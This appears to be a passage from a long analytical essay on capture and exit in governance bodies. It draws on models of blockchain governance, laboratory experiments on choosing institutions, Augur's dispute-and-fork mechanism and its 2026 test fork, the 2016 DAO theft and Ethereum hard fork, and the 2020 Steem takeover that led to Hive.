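The model has two firms, and each can run a pool, make machines, or do both. Many miners, each too small to affect a vote, buy machines and choose a pool by its fees and service. The pools then vote on two sets of rules, one that makes the coin more valuable and one that lowers the machine maker's costs. The set backed by a simple majority of the computing power takes effect for everyone in the next period.

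Suppose only one of the firms makes mining machines. It has a reason to charge low pool fees, because cheaper mining attracts more miners, who buy more machines. The other firm runs only a pool and earns nothing from machine sales, so it charges more. The machine maker's pool tends to attract most of the computing power, and the firm uses the votes that come with it to support rules that cut its own costs. Miners can switch to the other pool at any time, but each knows that leaving alone won't change the result, so each takes the lower fee.

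Users can also leave if they dislike the new rules. Demand for the coin then falls and so does its price, which makes mining less profitable and reduces machine sales. This could deter the machine maker, which might even raise its pool's fees to give up its majority and reassure miners. The other pool could also cut its fees to win the vote. Either move means giving up pool profits, and more of them when the coin's price is higher. Ferreira and colleagues show that however much damage the bad rules do, capture can persist if the coin's price is high enough to begin with, which makes successful blockchains easier to capture.

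Miners could change this by organising. If the captor's pool has 60% of the computing power, a random group of miners acting together needs only one sixth of the total to bring the rival pool level with it, which is enough in the model to defeat the captor's proposal. Doing so is worthwhile only if, for a typical member, the gain from a higher coin price exceeds the rival's extra fee. The captor might also behave well to protect its reputation, if miners would punish a bad vote in every later period. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that large numbers of potential miners would track past votes closely enough.

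Users in this model can exit by selling their coins, which pushes down the price, but they cannot fork the ledger and continue under the better rules, because the majority's choice binds everyone. That limits how far the result applies, since real miners and users do split chains. Bitmain, the Chinese company that the model most resembles, itself sponsored the split that created Bitcoin Cash in 2017. According to its 2018 prospectus, it had about 74.5% of the market for specialised mining machines. Ferreira and colleagues put the share of Bitcoin's computing power in pools affiliated with Bitmain at roughly 30% or more from October 2016 until early 2021, a large share but not the outright majority that one of the model's two firms can win.

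### When users choose their own chain

*The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance* (Lee, Moroz and Parkes, 2020) models a blockchain whose users can refuse the majority's choice. Someone proposes a fork with a new policy, and each user joins it or stays with the old chain. Users prefer different policies, and each loses utility equal to the square of the distance between their preferred policy and their chain's policy. They also gain up to α from the size of their chain's network.

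In ordinary elections, a moderate proposal usually attracts more support than an extreme one, but network effects can reverse this. Suppose users' favourite policies are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the old policy is 0, and α is 0.5. The model's equations imply that a fork at 0.3 attracts 5% of users, one at 0.5 attracts 25%, and one at 1 attracts 17%. The mildest fork does worst because it offers little in return for a smaller network. The most discontented user, at 1, gets a payoff of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 if everyone stays on the old chain, and would get −0.49 alone on a fork at 0.3. Alone on a fork at 0.5, the same user would get −0.25. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be why a large increase in Bitcoin's block size produced a lasting fork after smaller proposals had failed.

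This result follows from Lee and colleagues' description of users, but it falls outside the range of forks they set out to study. To make sure that each proposal has only one possible outcome, they restrict their analysis to forks at least √α (about 0.71 here) away from the old policy. For a fork with policy θ and a share q of users, the user who is just willing to join is at θ/2 − α[G(q) − G(1 − q)]/(2θ), where G measures how the network's value grows with its size. Once θ is at least √α, making the fork more extreme can only push that point further out, so support never rises. The increase from 5% to 25% therefore happens among milder forks, which the restriction excludes.

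If this model's result holds, people may not bother to leave an oversight body for a small improvement, whereas Berg and Berg's colonial examples seemed to favour forks that change little. The two ideas are compatible, because a fork could restore most of the old rules and still differ sharply from the captured body.

In the model, cryptocurrency exchanges provide outside recognition by listing only chains that have enough users. If the minimum is 10%, a fork that attracts fewer than 10% of users fails, and one that attracts more than 90% makes the old chain unusable, forcing the remaining users to follow. Third-party recognition can therefore help a majority escape a captor, but it can also let a majority impose its policy on a minority.

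People in control can use forks too. In 2015 the foundation behind Ethereum added code that would increasingly slow the existing chain after about a year. Users could avoid the slowdown only by accepting a later fork, and the forks that postponed it also contained other changes. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a possible way to make people more willing to accept change. In an extension of their model with several proposers, only one proposal gets users' attention, so someone may propose a hopeless fork just to crowd out a serious one. A captor could presumably sponsor such a decoy.

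Both sides of a split can survive. As Ferreira and colleagues recount, Biais, Bisière, Bouvard and Casamatta modelled mining as a coordination game in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (2019). Miners usually work on the longest version of a chain because they expect other miners to, but the model also has equilibria, outcomes no miner can improve on by acting alone, in which a chain divides and both versions last for ever. In the worked example, by contrast, an even balance between the two bodies would not last, because if one more person moved, the rest would benefit from following.

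### Why the models disagree

| Model | Can leavers carry on under rules they prefer? | What do people expect of one another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Yes, at a cost | Anything from nobody moving to everybody moving | The captor can take between 1 and 10 |
| Buterin's alarm | Yes, the system copies itself | Everyone will choose the honest copy | Nobody attempts capture |
| Ferreira and colleagues | No, the majority's rules bind all | No single miner can change the vote | Capture can persist |
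| Lee and colleagues | Yes, if enough users join | A single shared forecast, which proves correct | The old chain, the fork or both survive |
| Biais and co-authors | Yes | Several forecasts can each prove correct | Both chains may last |

Buterin's alarm and the mining model disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about how easily people can move to a better copy of the chain. If the miners could copy the chain at no cost and count on everyone to join the better version, the machine maker's majority would be worth very little. A bribed majority would be safe in Buterin's case if users could not tell which copy was honest, or stayed where they were out of habit.

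The models also judge forks differently. Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain Governance*, regard forks as undesirable, so they look for decision procedures that minimize hard forks. But a lack of forks is as ambiguous as the silence in Clark and colleagues' game, so it is weak evidence of good governance.

All these models assume that people know what those in control are doing to them. Members in the worked example know t exactly, and users in the Lee model know the policy of each chain. If a captor takes 6 but members believe it takes 1, they will stay even if they could coordinate perfectly. The models are therefore of little use for judging whether anyone notices capture.

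The models also restrict what a captor may do. Hurwicz distinguished the game that the law describes from the "true game", in which players can also cheat. The captor in the worked example can only choose how much to take, but a real one might also delete records, sue the organisers or threaten people's careers. If these tactics raised the moving cost from 1 to 5, members who acted together would tolerate a captor who took up to 5.

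The values of 10 and 1 are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for an actual oversight body. Even a researcher who knew every number in the example could not predict what a real group would do at t = 3, because everyone staying and everyone leaving are both consistent with those numbers.

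## Laboratory experiments and a live test of Augur

Laboratory experiments can show what people do when the theory allows either a mass departure or none at all. In a well-known experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006, participants could switch between sets of rules as often as they liked. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes that experiment and three later ones.

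### Choosing rules in the laboratory

The 84 participants played 30 rounds without knowing who the others were. At the start of each round, every participant joined one of two groups. Everyone then received 20 money units and could put any number into their group's common fund, which paid every member equally, whether or not they had contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each member ended the round with 52 units, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. But a member could earn even more by contributing nothing while the others contributed.

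Members of both groups saw what everyone in their own group had contributed. Members of one group could do nothing about it, while members of the other could spend one unit to either fine someone three units or give someone one unit.

| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of participants, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
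| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |

Most people chose the group without sanctions at first, and they earned more than the sanctioning group, whose members spent heavily on fining one another. People who contributed five units or fewer earned an average of 49.7 in the group without sanctions and 30.2 in the group with them. Everyone saw these results, and the number of free-riders in the group without sanctions rose in the second round.

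Free-riders in that group soon had few contributors left to exploit. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than these free-riders, and people moved there until the other group was almost empty.

The sanctioning group contributed more partly because its early members were more generous from the start. But about 80% of those who switched to it also raised their contribution, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything. Most newcomers (63%) also began fining low contributors as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving the fining to others.

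A small minority started this. In the first round, only 13% of participants joined the sanctioning group, contributed at least 15 units and fined others for giving little. They lost heavily early on, but fining cost them little once few people needed to be fined and many helped to do it. Towards the end, high contributors who fined others earned under 2% less than those who did not. This is encouraging for forks, because the founders did not have to persuade a large share of people to move at once and only had to keep going until the results were visible.

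Exit also did harm, because people used it to escape fines. Among those who moved from the sanctioning group to the lenient one, 71% cut their contribution, and 17% went from giving everything to giving nothing. This strategy failed only because free-riders need others to contribute. A factory that switches to a lenient inspector does not need other factories to be honest, so it could avoid strict inspection indefinitely.

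It is hard to tell whether the departures also hurt the people who stayed behind, as in Hirschman's declining school. Cooperation usually collapses in groups without sanctions even when nobody can leave, so contributions there would probably have fallen anyway.

The later experiments help explain why the better group succeeded. When its members could fine but not reward, it did just as well. When they could reward but not fine, contributions started fairly high and then fell, perhaps because people mostly rewarded those who were already contributing. Gürerk also gave some participants a record of how earlier players had fared in a group with fines. Those participants were less reluctant to join such a group, reached full contributions sooner and lost less to fines. Organisers of an unfamiliar kind of fork would have no such record to give people.

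Groups can also find better rules without anyone leaving. In another experiment, team leaders chose between rewarding and fining their teammates. Almost all began with rewards, but most had switched to fines by the end, when cooperation in the teams with rewards had broken down completely. These leaders contributed to the same project as their teams. The captor of an oversight body has no similar reason to switch to rules that work better.

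Members who can fine free-riders can also fine people who contribute generously, which economists call antisocial punishment. In a later experiment where participants chose their own institutions, Ernst Fehr and others found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions. This is a reason to let an overseer decide sanctions, provided that nobody captures the overseer.

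### What the laboratory leaves out

Gürerk's participants chose between two existing groups. The experimenters had written both sets of rules, and anyone could join either group without paying or asking permission. Nobody had to start the better group, fund it or get outsiders to accept it. Anyone who chose badly could switch back in the next round.

The participants also knew far more than members of a captured body would. After each round they received anonymous but detailed figures on everyone in both groups, so nobody could conceal that one set of rules was working badly. Nobody was in charge of the failing group, either. It lacked a rule, but no one was trying to keep it that way, delete its records or threaten people who left.

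The participants played for small, laboratory-sized sums. Some people will give up a few units to punish a free-rider, but this is only weak evidence that they would give up a salary. The participants also could not talk to one another, so they could not arrange to move together or put a complaint into words. The experiment therefore cannot show whether easy exit weakens voice.

Augur, a betting system with a fork written into its rules, supplies some of what is missing. People have put real money into it, and they forked it in 2026.

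### How Augur settles a dispute

Augur is a prediction market on Ethereum where people bet on future events. A program holds the bets and pays the winners, so no company can keep the money. Because the program cannot determine real-world outcomes, such as who won an election, Augur relies on the owners of 11 million tokens called REP, short for Reputation, to report them in return for a share of the fees. People who only want to bet do not need any REP.

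Version 2.0 of the design paper, *Augur* (2015), sets out the procedure. Whoever opens a market names a reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to give the answer, with a deposit of at least 0.35 REP behind it. The answer stands unless other people put enough REP on a different one to give it twice as much as all the other answers combined. The other side can then respond under the same rule. If the dispute ends without a fork, the losers forfeit their deposits. The program destroys a fifth of that REP and gives the rest to the winners, who earn 40% on their deposits.

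Deposits therefore grow quickly. Suppose a reporter truthfully answers "Yes" with 0.35 REP. A liar needs 0.70 REP to change the answer to "No". Defenders of the truth must then add 1.05 to bring the total on "Yes" to 1.40. The liar adds 2.10, the defenders add 4.20, and the deposits keep doubling. The twentieth deposit after the initial report is 275,251 REP, which passes the threshold of 275,000 (2.5% of all REP) at which Augur forks. By then the liar's side has deposited about 183,500 REP and the defenders about 367,000.

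Few people own that much, so the program lets many people share a deposit. Once a deposit reaches 0.02% of all REP, or 2,200 tokens, the program also makes the other side wait for the next weekly period before responding. In the example, the last seven deposits would each fall in a different week, which gives honest holders time to raise the money.

When the fork begins, the program closes the existing version of Augur, called a universe, to new markets and opens a new universe for each possible answer. A yes-or-no question produces Yes, No and Invalid universes, the last for questions that are too vague or have no correct answer on the list. Each holder has 60 days to move tokens into one of them and cannot move them again. Augur's *Forking Explained* warns that holders who do nothing will lose all their REP. The answer whose universe receives the most tokens wins, and unsettled bets in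 the old universe can move only to that one.

After a blockchain splits, its token holders can wait to see which ledger does better, but Augur holders have to choose a new universe. They can lose their whole holding by choosing wrongly, and doing nothing is not safe either. In the earlier worked example, the captor benefited from members who stayed because they expected everyone else to stay. Augur removes that advantage by closing the old universe to everyone.

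A captured testing institute would be unlikely to close itself at its critics' request. Its founders would have to put a rule requiring this in the charter from the start, and someone the captor did not control would have to enforce it.

### What a lie has to cost

To steal from Augur, an attacker can force a fork and move enough tokens into a false universe to make it the winner. Unsettled bets then move to that universe, where the attacker can use a majority of the tokens to decide them and, in the worst case, take all the money in them. Other betting services may copy Augur's answers without paying its fees, and the attacker could win bets there too.

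*Augur* derives a condition under which this would not pay. Let V be the value of all REP before the fork and W the most that an attacker could win. Let s be the share of REP that honest holders move to the truthful universe, and f the fraction of its value that a token keeps in the false one. The attacker has to move slightly more than s of all tokens to the false universe, and loses 1 − f of the value of each. The attack loses money if

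s × V × (1 − f) > W.

If s is more than one half, the attack cannot succeed at any price, because too few tokens remain for a false universe to win.

The paper assumes that s is about one half and f is zero, and it allows for bets on copycat services worth half as much as Augur's own. If Augur's own unsettled bets total I, then W is 1.5 × I. The condition becomes 0.5 × V > 1.5 × I, so the tokens must be worth more than three times Augur's own unsettled bets.

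Williams (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, put the price of REP at about $0.88 on 5 June 2026 and its total value at $9.72 million. On the paper's assumptions, an attacker would have had to destroy tokens worth $4.86 million, so Augur could have held up to $3.24 million in bets, with another $1.62 million on copycat services, before an attack became profitable. Less favourable assumptions lower the limit quickly.

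| REP moved to the truthful universe (s) | Value a false token keeps (f) | Attacker's loss | Bets Augur could safely hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $4.86 million | $3.24 million |
| 50% | 25% | $3.65 million | $2.43 million |
| 20% | 0% | $1.94 million | $1.30 million |
| 20% | 50% | $0.97 million | $0.65 million |

Nobody can know s or f before a fork, or how much people have bet on copycat services. *Augur* acknowledges these unknowns and allows a margin by aiming for REP tokens to be worth five times the bets. If they are worth less than that, the program raises its fee, which starts at 1% and can rise to 33.3%. This should discourage new bets and make the tokens more valuable. But the program adjusts the fee only once a week, so a rush of bets on a big match could leave Augur exposed for several days.

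Augur's forking design fixes a weakness of ordinary token votes, in which someone who sells a vote suffers only if the attack succeeds. Tokens moved to a false universe should lose their value even if that universe loses the fork. Borrowing tokens for an attack is also harder, because the borrower cannot move them back to the old universe to return them to the lender.

The condition does not cover an attacker who only wants to cause trouble. At $0.88 a token, the 183,500 REP that the liar's side spent in the example would cost about $161,000. For that amount, such an attacker could stop every other disputed market from settling for up to two months.

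### Would traders prefer the truth?

The argument for setting f at zero is that nobody wants to bet where the judges have lied. Without bets there are no fees, and a token that earns no fees is worth nothing to its owner. This seems right for a blatant lie about a famous event, but less convincing in other cases.

Unsettled bets follow the winning universe even if it is the false one. The money in them is an external asset, so honest holders who lose the fork keep their tokens and the rules but not the deposits. Bettors who want their money would have to deal with the false universe, and some of them would have gained from the lie. New bettors might still prefer the truthful universe, but it would have nothing to bet on at first. The false universe would have all the existing business, so it could well keep some of its value.

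People may also honestly disagree about the answer. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its own airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, and many US government sources confirmed it. But the terms of the bet required confirmation from the Department of Defense, which had not given any, so TradeSports paid out as if there had been no launch. *Augur* accepts that such a case could divide REP holders and leave tokens with some value in more than one universe. A dispute over a lenient inspector would probably be similar.

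The argument also assumes that REP gets its value from fees. By October 2025 Augur had no active markets, and so presumably almost no fees, yet traders were still paying for the tokens, presumably because they hoped Augur would revive. If hope of a revival can support the price, REP might not fall to zero in a universe with no bettors.

### The Moon Fork

Augur opened in 2018, and for years nobody forced a fork. Micah Zoltu, a developer who had contributed to Augur, said this was because its design makes an attack unprofitable. That may be true, but Augur may also have held too little money to be worth stealing.

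Zoltu decided to stage an attack. Omelchenko, in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*, reported that by 24 October 2025 Zoltu had collected 200,000 REP from people who knew they would lose it. This is a little more than the losing side needs in the example above. The Lituus Foundation, which oversees Augur's development, supported the idea of a test but took no part.

Zoltu also wanted to get rid of holders who had stopped paying attention. Augur was supposed to keep holders alert by paying fees only to those who took part each week, but without bets there were few fees to collect. Augur's old website no longer loaded properly, so Zoltu's team had to build basic new pages before anyone could report an answer or move tokens. Holders had always had the right to choose a universe, but by 2025 most could not easily have used it.

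Zoltu expected the dispute to take 12 to 20 weeks, but Augur described it on its blog as an eight-week contest and later announced that the fork had begun. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, a calendar of cryptocurrency events, gave 4 June 2026 as the expected date. If the fork started then, holders had until about 3 August to move. The disputed question concerned Artemis II, a NASA mission to the Moon, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a promotional article that calls the event the Moon Fork.

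Later token prices roughly fit Augur's design, in which a universe that people use should keep its value and an abandoned one should lose it. FX Empire's *AUGUR* quoted a token labelled REPV2_YES_1, apparently the one from the "Yes" universe, at about $0.84 on 31 August, only 5% below the price of REP in early June. CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* listed the old token at $0.16 on 1 October, 82% below its June price.

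I would not put much weight on these prices, though.

Williams recorded only about $11,500 of trading in REP in the 24 hours to noon on 5 June. A later quote of $0.59 for the old token came on a day when nobody traded it.

Prices also cannot show how many tokens went to each universe, so they do not test the assumption that half would move to the truthful one. They do not show how many holders missed the deadline either. CoinMarketCap lists 19,830 holders of the old token, but it still lists the full supply of 11 million, so it has evidently not removed the tokens that people moved.

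Even a full count would be weak evidence about a real attack. The attackers had announced their plan a year in advance and expected to lose. They chose a question about one of the most closely watched events of the year, and there were no active bets to steal when they raised the money. Holders had no reason to pick anything but the true answer. The fork could show whether the program worked and whether people took part in time, but not what they would do if they could profit from lying.

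It was also slow, because eight weeks of dispute and 60 days of moving REP come to almost four months, although the fork can settle the question sooner if more than half of all REP reaches one universe. That may be an acceptable wait for a bettor's payout, but it is usually too long for a safety inspector.

### Making an attacker pay twice

The Lituus Foundation published a redesign in January 2026, before the fork. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes it as a service that would settle disputed questions for other prediction markets and financial programs. The redesign keeps the fork but adds an auction afterward, in which the program creates new REP and sells it to the highest bidders. An attacker who has already paid for a majority would then have to outbid everyone else to keep that majority.

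The foundation estimates that this would raise the cost of an attack from about 92% of the value of all REP to about 134%, or from $8.9 million to $13.0 million at the June 2026 price. With the same allowance for copycat services as before, Augur could safely hold about $8.7 million in bets instead of $6.0 million. The older paper put the minimum cost at half the value of all REP, so the two papers evidently measure an attack differently, and the 46% increase is probably more informative than either total. An attack would still become cheaper whenever the price of REP fell, because both papers estimate its cost as a share of the token's total value.

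The redesign paper calls truth-telling a "strictly dominant strategy", meaning it is the best choice for each holder whatever the others do. That is hard to believe of any fork. If nearly all holders and bettors moved to a false universe and stayed there, the few who had told the truth would own tokens that nobody used. The auction makes it more expensive to buy such a majority, but it does not help if people join the false side because they expect everyone else to. The bidders would also have to guess which side others would join before deciding what the new tokens were worth.

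## Ethereum in 2016 and Steem in 2020

In two earlier blockchain splits, the attackers meant to win and users had a lot to lose. In 2016 most of Ethereum's miners adopted new software that took back stolen funds. In 2020 users of Steem, a blockchain built for a social network, copied the blockchain after a businessman took control of the body that ran it.

### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether and voted on what to fund. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 people put in 12.7 million ether, worth about $150 million and equal to 14% of all ether in existence.

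Investors who disagreed with the rest could take their share and split off into a new fund. On 17 June 2016 someone used this right of exit to rob the others. *Philosophical Foundations of Cryptocurrency Splits* (Kohn Faran and Granot, 2025) explains that the program sent leavers their ether before reducing their balances, so the attacker's code could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, valued in reports at $40 million to $60 million.

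The rules for leaving also gave everyone else time to respond. Buterin wrote that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the ether had gone into a new fund that could pay nothing out for about 27 days. The post described a possible soft fork, under which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. According to Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum soft fork DoS vector* (2016), volunteers meanwhile used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, out of the attacker's reach.

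The investors could not have recovered their money by forking The DAO, because a copy would have held no ether. Like the borrowers in Buterin's later MakerDAO example, they needed a change to Ethereum itself. Buterin seems to have seen the general problem at once. In the same post, he advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into any one program, but made an exception for systems whose value depended on agreement outside Ethereum, since a community could easily fork those.

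Everyone noticed the loss within hours, but some did not consider it a theft. Kohn Faran and Granot describe a minority view that the program was the contract and the attacker had only done what it allowed. Most users replied that few investors could read code, and that investors had reasonably expected their money to be safe.

### The soft fork fails

On 24 June the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, released software that let miners vote on the freeze. Szilágyi explained the method in *DAO Wars* (2016). Every Ethereum block has a limit on the computing work its transactions may require, measured in units called gas. Miners who wanted the freeze would lower the limit from 4.7 million to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, about six days after the release. Miners who did not install the software counted as voting against the freeze.

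Most miners belonged to pools, which polled their members. A user in the forum thread *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016) calculated that only about 19% of the computing power in one pool, Ethpool, had voted for the freeze, while roughly 6% had voted against it and 75% had not voted. The user asked why the pool should then use all of its power to support the change. The operators counted only the votes cast, about three quarters of which were in favour.

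Two days before the deadline, Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, pointed out a flaw in the soft fork. On Ethereum, the sender of a transaction pays for the computing work even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO and, if it did, discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could send many transactions that each did a lot of pointless computation and touched The DAO only at the end. This would cost the attacker almost nothing, and miners could end up producing mostly empty blocks.

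The foundation confirmed the problem the same day, and Lange rated both its likelihood and its severity as high in *Security Alert* (2016). Within hours miners began to reverse their votes, and the soft fork never took effect. Sirer then argued in Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* that the flaw was a hidden strength, because it would also stop a corrupt majority of miners from blocking transactions they disliked. The flaw does protect against one kind of capture, but it also left The DAO's investors with only two options, a hard fork or losing between 30% and 100% of their money.

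### The July hard fork

Wilcke announced the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to a program that only paid refunds, at one ether per 100 DAO tokens. Ether holders could vote on the plan, and the result would decide whether the foundation's software adopted the fork by default.

The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether, and roughly 85% of miners followed it, as Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). By then investors had got back about 4.5 million ether. The fork added one transfer that the ordinary rules would have forbidden, because the people who controlled the ether had not authorised it. The record of the theft remained, although Fortune's *Ethereum fall out* (2016) called the fork a full rollback.

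The fork came 33 days after the theft, several days later than the 27 days Buterin had mentioned. According to Hacking Distributed, the attacker could only begin the withdrawal process after those 27 days, which is presumably why the ether was still there. If The DAO had paid leavers immediately, the attacker could have sold the ether long before anyone agreed on a response.

### Did a few developers decide?

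Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. But Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers had lobbied for the fork, and the fork's opponents had several reasons to think the developers had really made the decision.

Ether holders voted on the fork by sending an empty transaction to a "yes" or "no" address, and each vote counted in proportion to the ether in the account. Turnout was 4.5%, a figure that Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin* takes from Buterin's own writing. Holders of just over 2.25% of all ether could therefore have set the default for everyone. The DAO had raised about three times as much ether as took part in the vote. The count took place at block 1,894,000, only about four days before the fork.

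Some developers also had money at stake. William Mougayar defended the fork in the comments on *Hard Forks*, a post by the investor Fred Wilson on AVC. He acknowledged that some of the developers owned part of The DAO but said this had not driven the decision. Another commenter compared the fork to a bank bailout. Kohn Faran and Granot report a harsher charge, that the fork was a corrupt act to benefit people close to the foundation.

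The developers' defenders could answer that nobody had to accept the fork. The foundation's own software included a setting to refuse it, and anyone who ignored the update stayed on the old chain. In IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, Buterin said hard forks were more democratic than soft forks because the whole community had to take part, not just a few miners. The foundation was also divided over the fork. Its lead designer, Alex Van de Sande, opposed it at first and warned of a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take people's property.

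Each user was free to refuse, but refusing did little good unless others refused too. Ethpool polled its members again on the hard fork, and this time 65% of the votes were against it. The pool mined the new chain anyway. Its operators explained that all the other major pools supported the fork, and that they would not risk their members' income on a chain that would probably be abandoned. In the earlier worked example, members stay with a captor because they expect others to stay, and the same kind of expectation led Ethpool's operators to move.

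In that situation, much depends on whoever shapes people's expectations. Nathan Schneider, who edited Buterin's *Proof of Stake*, writes that Buterin had become Ethereum's "benevolent dictator", more through people's trust in him than through any formal position. The developers could not force anyone to follow them, but they wrote the proposal and set the timetable, and a very small vote settled the default in their favor. Since most people had no strong view, this was probably enough to get them to follow.

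### Ethereum Classic

On 26 July the foundation committed its resources to the new chain, which kept the name Ethereum (Buterin, *Onward from the Hard Fork*, 2016). Those who refused the fork kept the original ledger and rules but had to call their chain Ethereum Classic. Most people followed Ethereum's leaders to the new chain, although both sides could claim continuity, one through the leaders and the other through the original records.

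Ordinary holders now had coins on both chains and did not have to choose between them. But until they moved their coins to separate accounts, someone could copy a payment they made on one chain and repeat it on the other.

Ethereum Classic survived, but it is much smaller than Ethereum. Kohn Faran and Granot put its share of the two chains' combined value at 0.9% in January 2025. In May 2026 MyToken listed it at about $1.3 billion and Ethereum at about $290 billion, a share of roughly 0.45%. It was still worth $1.32 billion on 9 September, according to Williams in *Ethereum Classic Trading 15.6% Higher Over Last Week (ETC)* (2026).

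The dissenters could not copy the computing power that protected Ethereum. For years the two chains used much the same mining method, so a small share of Ethereum's miners could have overwhelmed the dissenters' smaller chain. Attackers overwhelmed it more than once. Forkast's *Ethereum Classic surges on 79% weekly rally* refers to its "51% attacks", in which someone with most of a chain's mining power replaces recent blocks and can spend the same coins twice.

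Ethereum Classic's security later improved for reasons that had little to do with its users. In September 2022 Ethereum gave up mining and began to rely on validators' deposits, so its miners needed somewhere else to use their machines. Fortune's *Ethereum Classic sees double digit jump as merge begins* (2022) put Ethereum Classic's mining power at 51.6 trillion calculations a second just before the change. It passed 300 trillion in 2025, according to Yellow's *Ethereum Classic*, but a 2026 reading on CoinDesk's *Ethereum Classic* price page was about 170 trillion, so a good part of that power has evidently left. Yellow's *Ethereum Classic* also describes most of the chain's 30,000 to 50,000 daily transactions as speculative.

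### The takeover of Steem

Steem's main application was Steemit, a website that paid people in tokens for popular posts. Token holders elected the validators, called witnesses, and each vote counted in proportion to the voter's tokens. The top 20 witnesses produced almost all the blocks and decided which rule changes to adopt.

*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that even before the takeover, Steem's leading seats rarely changed hands and a few large holders may have controlled them. The paper also considers what would happen if someone copied the whole system and called it Steemit-2. It concludes that the users, or more precisely the token holders, would determine which version was the real one, a choice they faced within a year.

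In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought Steemit Inc., the company behind the website. The company owned a large share of Steem's tokens, usually put at about 20%, although *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on token-governed bodies, gives 30%. According to *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (2025), by Ba, Dileo and colleagues, the company's founder had set these tokens aside to pay for development and had promised not to vote with them. Nothing guaranteed that a new owner would keep this promise.

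The witnesses acted first, adopting a soft fork on 24 February that stopped the company's tokens from voting. ForkLog quotes a critic who suspected the witnesses of protecting their own positions and said that all of the top 20 should step down. Sun sounded conciliatory and invited the top 50 witnesses to a meeting on 6 March.

On 2 March 2020, three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up more than 42 million tokens, which gave them the right to vote. They voted for Sun's candidates, and all of the top 20 witnesses lost their places, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. The new witnesses immediately restored the company's votes.

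Most of the exchanges' tokens belonged to customers, who had left them there to trade or for safekeeping. The exchanges could vote with these tokens, but the customers would bear the loss if the tokens fell in value. This was close to the borrowed-vote attack Buterin described, except that nobody had to take out a loan.

The next day, The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that the exchanges Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes and denied taking bribes. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer and the head of communications. ForkLog reported that about an hour after Binance's announcement, Sun said the aim had never been to take over the network, only to protect private property from "malicious hackers". Protest had removed some of Sun's most important allies within about a day, but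 the old witnesses still lacked secure control, and both sides kept competing for the seats.

On 18 March, The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020) described a plan to copy the chain under the name Hive. Hive launched two days later, 18 days after the takeover. It kept all account names, posts and balances, except the balances of those behind the takeover. Hive also added a delay before new voting power takes effect, to give users some warning of another sudden purchase.

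### Who moved to Hive

Because Hive copied every account, researchers could see which accounts each chain kept without guessing which accounts matched. Ba and colleagues followed the accounts until January 2021 and studied social activity, such as posting and voting on posts, separately from financial activity, such as payments.

| | Social activity | Financial activity |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts before the split | 1,352,114 | 1,247,587 |
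| Inactive afterwards | 1,287,321 | 1,218,535 |
| Active on Steem only | 43,339 | 12,757 |
| Active on Hive | 21,454 | 16,295 |
| Hive's share of active accounts | 33% | 56% |

More than 95% of the accounts did nothing on either chain, and many of them had probably been idle for years. Among those still active, a third used Hive socially and more than half used it for financial transactions. These figures overstate the move to Hive, because Ba and colleagues counted an account as having moved if it did anything there, even if it also stayed on Steem. The figures also cover accounts, not people or applications. Steem hosted video and fitness services, and a single service could bring many users with it to Hive or keep them on Steem.

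Galdeman, Zignani and Gaito's *User migration across Web3 online social networks* used a stricter test, counting an account as having moved only if at least 75% of its activity in its last active month was on Hive. By this measure, 11 of the 21 accounts that had served most often as witnesses moved their social activity to Hive, while 54.8% of all active users stayed on Steem. Seven of those 11 used both chains for some months before settling on Hive.

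People connected to the leading witnesses were 11.7 percentage points more likely to move than others. Galdeman and colleagues interpret this as influence, and it may be. But people who followed a witness closely were probably also more interested in how Steem was run, and might have left anyway.

Ba and colleagues found that groups on the edge of the network were more likely to leave, while groups whose members often paid one another tended to stay. The density of payments within a group correlated at 0.58 with the number of members who stayed. This fits the theory of network effects, since people with many trading partners on Steem had more to lose by leaving. The best-connected members of an oversight body may likewise be the hardest to move to a fork.

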